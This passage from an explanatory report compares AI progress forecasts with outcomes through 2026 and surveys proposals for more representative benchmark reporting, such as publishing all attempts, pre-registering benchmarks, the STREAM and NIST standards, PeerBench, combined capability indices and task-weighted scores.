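Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site listed a problem as open when Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, because they may be in another language or describe a problem in different terms, but it takes a different ability from solving the problem.

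In January 2026, less than three months after the correction, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less on their own, and that nobody had found an earlier solution in the literature. This contradicted what someone could easily have concluded from the correction, that AI was unable to solve open problems.

### The proofs of 2026

Larger results followed. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

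The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force, as Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

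The dispute affects what the milestone shows about AI, but not whether the theorem is true. If the agents came up with the method, they supplied the kind of idea that critics thought models lacked. If they built on a method that people had already found, they still did an enormous amount of difficult mathematics, but the result is weaker evidence of originality.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is like the better-known determinant except that every term is added and none is subtracted. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables. The proofs show that for permanents, the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size, as Scott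 Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). In the same month, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and another of the Millennium Prize problems.

Few forecasters expected this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. In July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

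Some of the low forecasts are less wrong than they look, because the question required a slow process of official recognition. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The solution had to be recognized by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes and waits at least two years after publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at 2% because of this rule. He will probably be right, since a solution published in September 2026 cannot count before September 2028. For 2030 he forecast 40%, while the median expert and the median superforecaster both said about 20%. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires AI to work independently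 and a journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. A waiting period of a few years cannot explain the researchers' estimate of 2054.

### Failures that critics chose

Critics of AI also cite milestones, and some have held up as poorly as the Erdős claim. In 2024, many people shared screenshots of chatbots saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. Language models receive text as tokens, which often contain several letters, rather than letter by letter. The mistake was real, but it was poor evidence of how well models do tasks that don't involve spelling.

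OpenAI showed its o1-preview model correctly counting the r's in "strawberry" in September 2024, within months of the screenshots becoming popular. But when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it made the same kind of mistake, telling some users that "blueberry" had three b's. By August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had listed counting the r's in "strawberry" among the things models could do. De Neufville, a forecaster, also reversed a judgment from a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

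*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), a paper from Apple, made a more careful case against AI. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues used puzzles of adjustable difficulty to test models that reason at length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy collapsed as the researchers added more. Telling the models how to solve the puzzle did not help. Many readers took the paper as proof that such models do not really reason.

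Critics soon found problems with the tests. Alex Lawsen, in a reply that began partly as a joke and contained its own mistakes, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model that correctly gave up got no credit. Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers. Moving a tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would need some 330,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. But ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, and the models already failed at that size, so lack of room explains only the failures on the largest puzzles.

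Small slips may explain much of the rest. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks (255 moves) 77% of the time, with ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and with 12 disks (4,095 moves) only 2% of the time. Its success rate can therefore collapse even if it still understands the puzzle and its error rate per move stays the same. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025) and found support for both sides. Models easily solved large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers removed the impossible ones, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks.

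That same month, models reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave each move to a small language model as a separate task and used repeated votes to catch mistakes. This shows that people could get around the weakness within five months, but much of the success came from the splitting and voting, so it does not show that one model could have written out the whole solution. The weakness was still worth knowing about, because an agent that makes one mistake in a thousand steps will often spoil a long job unless something checks its work.

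### The size of the errors

Benchmark points, dollars and theorems have no common unit, but years do. The table compares when forecasters expected something with when it happened.

| What they forecast | Who | Expected | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | AI researchers | about 2054 | September 2026 | about 28 years too late |
| 33% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | LEAP experts | end of 2030 | around the end of 2025 | about 5 years too late |
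| $90 billion revenue rate for OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | end of 2026 | by July 2026 | at least 5 months too late |
| AI writes 90% of code | Anthropic's leader | by September 2025 | September 2026, at Anthropic | at least 1 year too early |
| Radiologists become obsolete | Geoffrey Hinton | by 2021 | not yet | at least 5 years too early |

In the forecasts scored so far, specialists erred most by expecting too little progress, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and people can use it without reorganizing a workplace. Company leaders and famous enthusiasts expected too much, mainly about jobs and general ability. Most forecasters have so far been right to expect little change in GDP and employment, but their forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet.

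Whether the public expects more or less progress than experts depends on the question. LEAP's public panel expected less than its experts did on most technical measures. Yet the median adult in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey expected general intelligence within two years, while LEAP's experts, using a demanding definition of AGI, gave a median date of 2050. A person can easily hold both of the public's beliefs, because few people have a definite test in mind when asked about general intelligence, and few have heard of technical measures such as time horizons.

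## Proposals for more representative public reporting

Most proposals for better reporting of AI results address a single cause of distortion, such as hidden attempts or leaked test questions. Some are already in use, but mainly on a small scale or for tests of dangerous abilities.

### Publishing attempts and failures

The simplest remedy for selective reporting is to publish the number of versions tested. If Alder, the invented tax-software company, tries ten versions of its model on TaxCheck, it would report all ten scores rather than only the one it advertises. Singh and colleagues, who counted Meta's 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, wanted the site to limit private testing and publish every score, including those of dropped versions. The site's operators objected that it makes no sense to show scores for models nobody else can try. But the number of versions would be useful even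 without their scores, because Yang and Chen's hidden-selection curves show how many versions a company could try before selection alone might explain its lead.

Companies could still argue about what counts as an attempt, since a developer saves many copies of a model during training and may run quick tests on all of them. A workable rule would be to count every run whose score someone saw before deciding what to release. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes close to this rule. It advises testers who adjust their prompts or scoring between runs to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as the first guidance of this kind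 from the network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance is for outside testers, and developers are not obliged to follow it.

A company can also commit in advance to a fixed set of benchmarks. Alder would name its nine benchmarks before testing and then report all nine, so it could not feature only the best three. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, committed to its benchmarks before it evaluated DeepSeek V4. A company that wants to keep its plan from rivals can publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the plan. Nobody can work out the plan from the hash, but once the company releases the plan, anyone can check that the two match.

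Medical researchers have tried advance commitment on a large scale. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large US-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, after researchers began registering their main outcome in advance. Other changes, such as better care for the comparison groups, may explain part of the drop. Registration needs enforcement. Ben Goldacre's team compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly.

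A fixed list of AI benchmarks chosen in January may be saturated by June. A company could add newer tests as long as it labeled them as later additions and still reported the old ones.

Some reporting of failures already exists. OpenAI's November report on its own agents gave success rates for different kinds of research work, the lowest of which was 25%. Readers learn far more from such rates than from a list of successes. If a company publishes its failure rate and a random sample of failed attempts, readers can judge how typical the most absurd failures are. Critics can quote those failures out of context, but they can already do that. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers analyze the errors models make, which would show whether the failures have a common cause.

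### Describing the test conditions

The most detailed proposal on test conditions is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Researchers at METR, SecureBio, GovAI and other organizations wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

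- how the test relates to a real danger, with an example question and answer
- how many questions there were, and who or what graded them
- which version of the model the testers used, with what safeguards, prompts and tools
- typical and best scores, margins of error and the number of runs
- how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison was not possible
- what the developer concluded, what result would have changed that conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed

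A three-page template is meant to make this easier for companies. The standard covers only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a poor test well.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. The study counts 23 criteria, probably because some of the standard's 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report included an example question, a full account of the prompts and tools, or a specific result that would have changed the developer's conclusions.

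These omissions can change what a score seems to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology labs, which suggested no progress. OpenAI used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest, though the experts faced a harder format on one of these. In both cases, fuller reporting would have made the model look more capable.

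All three analysts had helped write the STREAM standard, and some of their ratings were judgment calls. They did let the companies comment on the ratings before publication. The analysts chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the average report was probably worse. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the study does not show whether companies have adopted it.

NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, has proposed a broader set of voluntary guidelines. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises testers to give margins of error and avoid claims that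 go beyond what they tested.

AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft. The international network's guidance cited the draft version in July, and NIST's news list for the center showed no final version in early December. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has since published another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and is taking comments on it until February 2027.

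The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the draft overlooks readers without technical training, although test results increasingly affect regulation and insurance. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff but expects better test reports to benefit anyone who reads them. Better reports may help officials with expert advisers, but they are less likely to help newspaper readers, who will never see them. The international network's guidance does not address this problem either, because it leaves out how to interpret results.

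Standard conditions can also be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another and lead testers to understate what it can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always grading models in the same way, but allowing different prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Anyone publishing a table of results would then need to state whether all the models were given the same prompts and settings.

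AI companies have begun to give their own advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers how to design, run and report tests of whether a model is likely to contribute to harm. It acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

### Secret questions and audited tests

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system that would make AI tests more like supervised school exams. A network of reviewers would write the questions and keep them secret until the test. Every model would run in the same sealed computing environment, which would log its answers. After each round, the organizers would replace a fixed share of the questions and could publish the old ones for others to inspect. A developer that obtained the questions in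 advance would be disqualified.

Secret tests give a lot of power to whoever runs them, since outsiders cannot see whether the questions are fair or the grading is right. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) makes a similar argument for open tests, whose methods, code and data anyone can examine and reuse. PeerBench addresses this problem by publishing hashes of the questions and answers before the test and revealing a random selection afterwards. The hashes prove that nobody changed the questions after they were published, and the selection lets other reviewers check their quality. Wohnig and colleagues intend PeerBench to work alongside open benchmarks, but it is so far only a prototype.

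Testing in a sealed environment also requires a company to hand over a copy of its model, which may be worth billions of dollars. If the testers instead send questions to the company's own servers, the company could keep a record of them, so the questions might no longer be new in a second test.

A government version of secret testing began in summer 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program runs models on test data kept from developers. Participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases accepts only a few outside models and covers a few narrow areas. NIST warned people not to read too much into the early results, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

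For tests that are already public, Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people checked the benchmark, which tasks they removed, any unstated grading requirements, and how they tried to detect leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. A reader who saw a model score 80% overall but 65% on the cleaner part would know not to rely on the 80%.

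Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a private coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing how it had built or checked the test. It gave no scores for other companies' models.

A benchmark may be obsolete by the time auditors finish checking it. OpenAI needed at least six engineers for each of the 138 tasks it checked in SWE-bench Verified. AI agents can do a cheaper first pass, but the one Wang and colleagues tested missed a third of the known faults in one benchmark. A late audit would still be useful, because people keep citing old scores. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Rigor and Reality* that benchmarks lack the version numbers and retirement notices that software libraries have.

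In the same study, Li and colleagues interviewed five people who develop AI safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they did not use published benchmarks for their safety decisions and relied instead on internal tests, user logs and feedback. Five people cannot represent the industry, but if the practice is common, even a perfect public leaderboard would leave out much of the evidence that companies use.

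### Combining many benchmarks

A benchmark can also mislead because of how its makers chose the questions. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which makes those five look worse than newer models. In an extreme case, two equally good models each solve half of a large set of problems. If a tester keeps only the problems that the first solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second 0%.

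Combining many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes and regularly updates, uses a method that Ho and colleagues developed. It assumes that

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

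The scale needs a fixed point, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, which predicts a WinoGrande score of

1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) ≈ 0.83

or 83%. OpenAI had reported 87.5%, so the prediction is close but not exact. The table adds GPT-5 and an invented harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | *D* | *α* | GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60) | GPT-5 (*C* = 2.65) |
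|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
| Invented harder test | 2.5 | 3 | 6% | 61% |

The same difference in capability looks like a gain of 10 points on one test and 55 on the other. A company could present its new model as a small improvement or a revolution by choosing which test to report, but the difference on the index is 1.05 in both cases.

A computer estimates *C*, *D* and *α* by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Different models can have scores on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap.

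The combined scale makes some races between models look less exciting. When Ho and colleagues published it, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is a little over four months of progress at the leading models' usual rate of 0.55 units a year.

The method treats ability as a single number, which hides differences such as Claude models' better results on code than on images. The number still accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. Selective reporting can still bias it, however. The study included any model with scores on at least four benchmarks, so if a developer published only four flattering scores, the estimate would be too high. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running some of the tests itself under the same conditions for every model.

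### Profiles and samples of real work

Scoring different abilities separately avoids reducing AI ability to a single number. In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. They rate AI on nine five-level scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotics. Level 5 corresponds to full human ability. The first ratings were all at level 2 or 3.

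A teacher or an official can understand a profile based on the OECD indicators without knowing what GPQA Diamond is. But expert panels work slowly, and five levels are coarse. The first ratings described AI in late 2024 and put problem solving at level 2, less than two years before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. More frequent updates would help, but a single level would still have to cover both advanced mathematics and planning a delivery route. The indicators are therefore better for showing broad gaps, such as the one between language and robotics, than for tracking the latest progress.

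Testers can also sample tasks from real occupations, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index partly do. To make the result representative, they would weight each kind of task by how much of the job it takes up. Suppose accountants spend 30% of their time applying tax rules, 50% sorting out clients' records and 20% checking other people's work. If Alder's model scores 86%, 40% and 60% on these, its weighted score is

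0.3 × 86 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 57.8%

which describes the job much better than the 86% in the press release.

The weights are easier to find than the tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to grade automatically can push testers towards tasks a machine can score. An accounting test might then leave out sorting a client's records. Alder could report that its test covered only half of an accountant's working time and give no result for the other half.

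### Rewriting the bar exam announcement

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. An announcement that followed the proposals above might read:

> GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass in every state that uses it and higher than an estimated 62% of first-time test takers. It outscored about 79% of them on multiple choice and about 42% on written work. It answered 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and would probably score between 70% and 82% on new questions of the same kind. The written score is less certain because the graders knew that an AI had written the answers and had no official grading guide. The testers also split the essay questions into parts, which human candidates have to do for themselves. They tried [number] combinations of prompts and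 settings, and the appendix lists every result. Nobody tested whether GPT-4 can interview a client, find the relevant documents or handle a case from start to finish.

The range for multiple choice comes from the standard error on 200 questions:

√(0.757 × 0.243 / 200) ≈ 0.030

Taking about 1.96 standard errors on each side of 75.7% gives a range of 70% to 82%. The range applies to new questions, since we already know how many of these 200 the model got right. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) develop this distinction in a NIST report, using statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty to work out how well a score carries over to similar questions. They demonstrate the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. The 70% to 82% range does not cover other sources of uncertainty, such as a different prompt.

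OpenAI could have written most of this at the time. The percentiles for first-time takers come from Martínez's later estimates, but a chart of July bar exam scores already existed, and GPT-4 would have ranked near the 68th percentile on it. Only the testers can supply the missing number.

Few newspapers would print all three paragraphs, so the most important qualification has to be part of the main claim, where an editor cannot easily cut it. "GPT-4 passes bar exam, beating most first-time takers" is short enough for a headline, names the reference group, and still describes an impressive result.

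### What fuller reporting costs

Large benchmarks are expensive to run. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* that grading alone can take hundreds of hours of human work or thousands of dollars' worth of AI use. Reporting ten versions on nine benchmarks would multiply that cost and burden a small company more than OpenAI.

One proposal is adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question according to how well the AI model has done so far. It uses a formula much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with a difficulty for every question. Under this formula, a question is most informative when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly, because the information it provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. That is 0.25 for a question with a 50% chance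 and about 0.02 for one with a 98% chance, so one well-chosen question can replace about 13 easy ones. Stanford University's HELM testing framework already includes the method. Like the index, it depends on the questions measuring a single ability, and their difficulty must be estimated first.

Writing reports also takes time, though a common format could reduce the work. NIST's draft standard for AI documentation says that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect standard practices to make documents easier to write and read.

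Secrecy is harder to avoid for dangerous abilities. A detailed report on a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and published questions can end up in training data. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This works only if readers trust the body and it has time to check the details. Publishing a single example question, with parts blacked out if necessary, would often tell readers a good deal about the test while revealing little to an attacker. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but included no example, so readers could not tell whether it tested simple facts or complicated planning.

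Careful testing also delays results. If a representative test takes three months, a newer model may come out before the results do. Companies could publish quick results and mark them as provisional, as Chatbot Arena promised to do for some scores, but people usually remember the first number. For a dangerous ability, waiting for a perfect report could be worse than publishing a rough one.

An average score can hide the most important result. Suppose two models are tested in five areas, including hacking. One scores 60% in every area. The other scores 95% in hacking and about 51% in each of the rest, which also averages 60%. The difference might not matter to a company choosing an office assistant, but it should matter to a government worried about cyberattacks. Public reports should therefore show the separate scores next to any combined score and list any dangerous ability by itself.

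### Whether better reports improve readers' beliefs

No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these proposals gives readers more accurate beliefs about AI. The studies of STREAM and AI benchmarks examine what reports contain but do not measure what people conclude from them.

Research on health news gives some reason for hope, because it suggests that journalists often repeat a press release's level of caution. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a press release exaggerated what had caused an effect, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release was accurate. The exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage. The study was observational, so some of the difference may have other causes.

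Readers may still trust figures that are reported with margins of error. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range made people see a figure as less certain but only slightly reduced their trust in it. Vague statements that a figure was uncertain reduced trust more. None of the figures were about AI, and readers who see that a number is uncertain may still not know what an AI can do.

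Researchers could add the rewritten announcement to the bar exam experiment suggested earlier and compare readers' predictions about GPT-4's legal work with its real results. Measuring only whether readers were less impressed would not be enough, because a report could make people more skeptical but less accurate.
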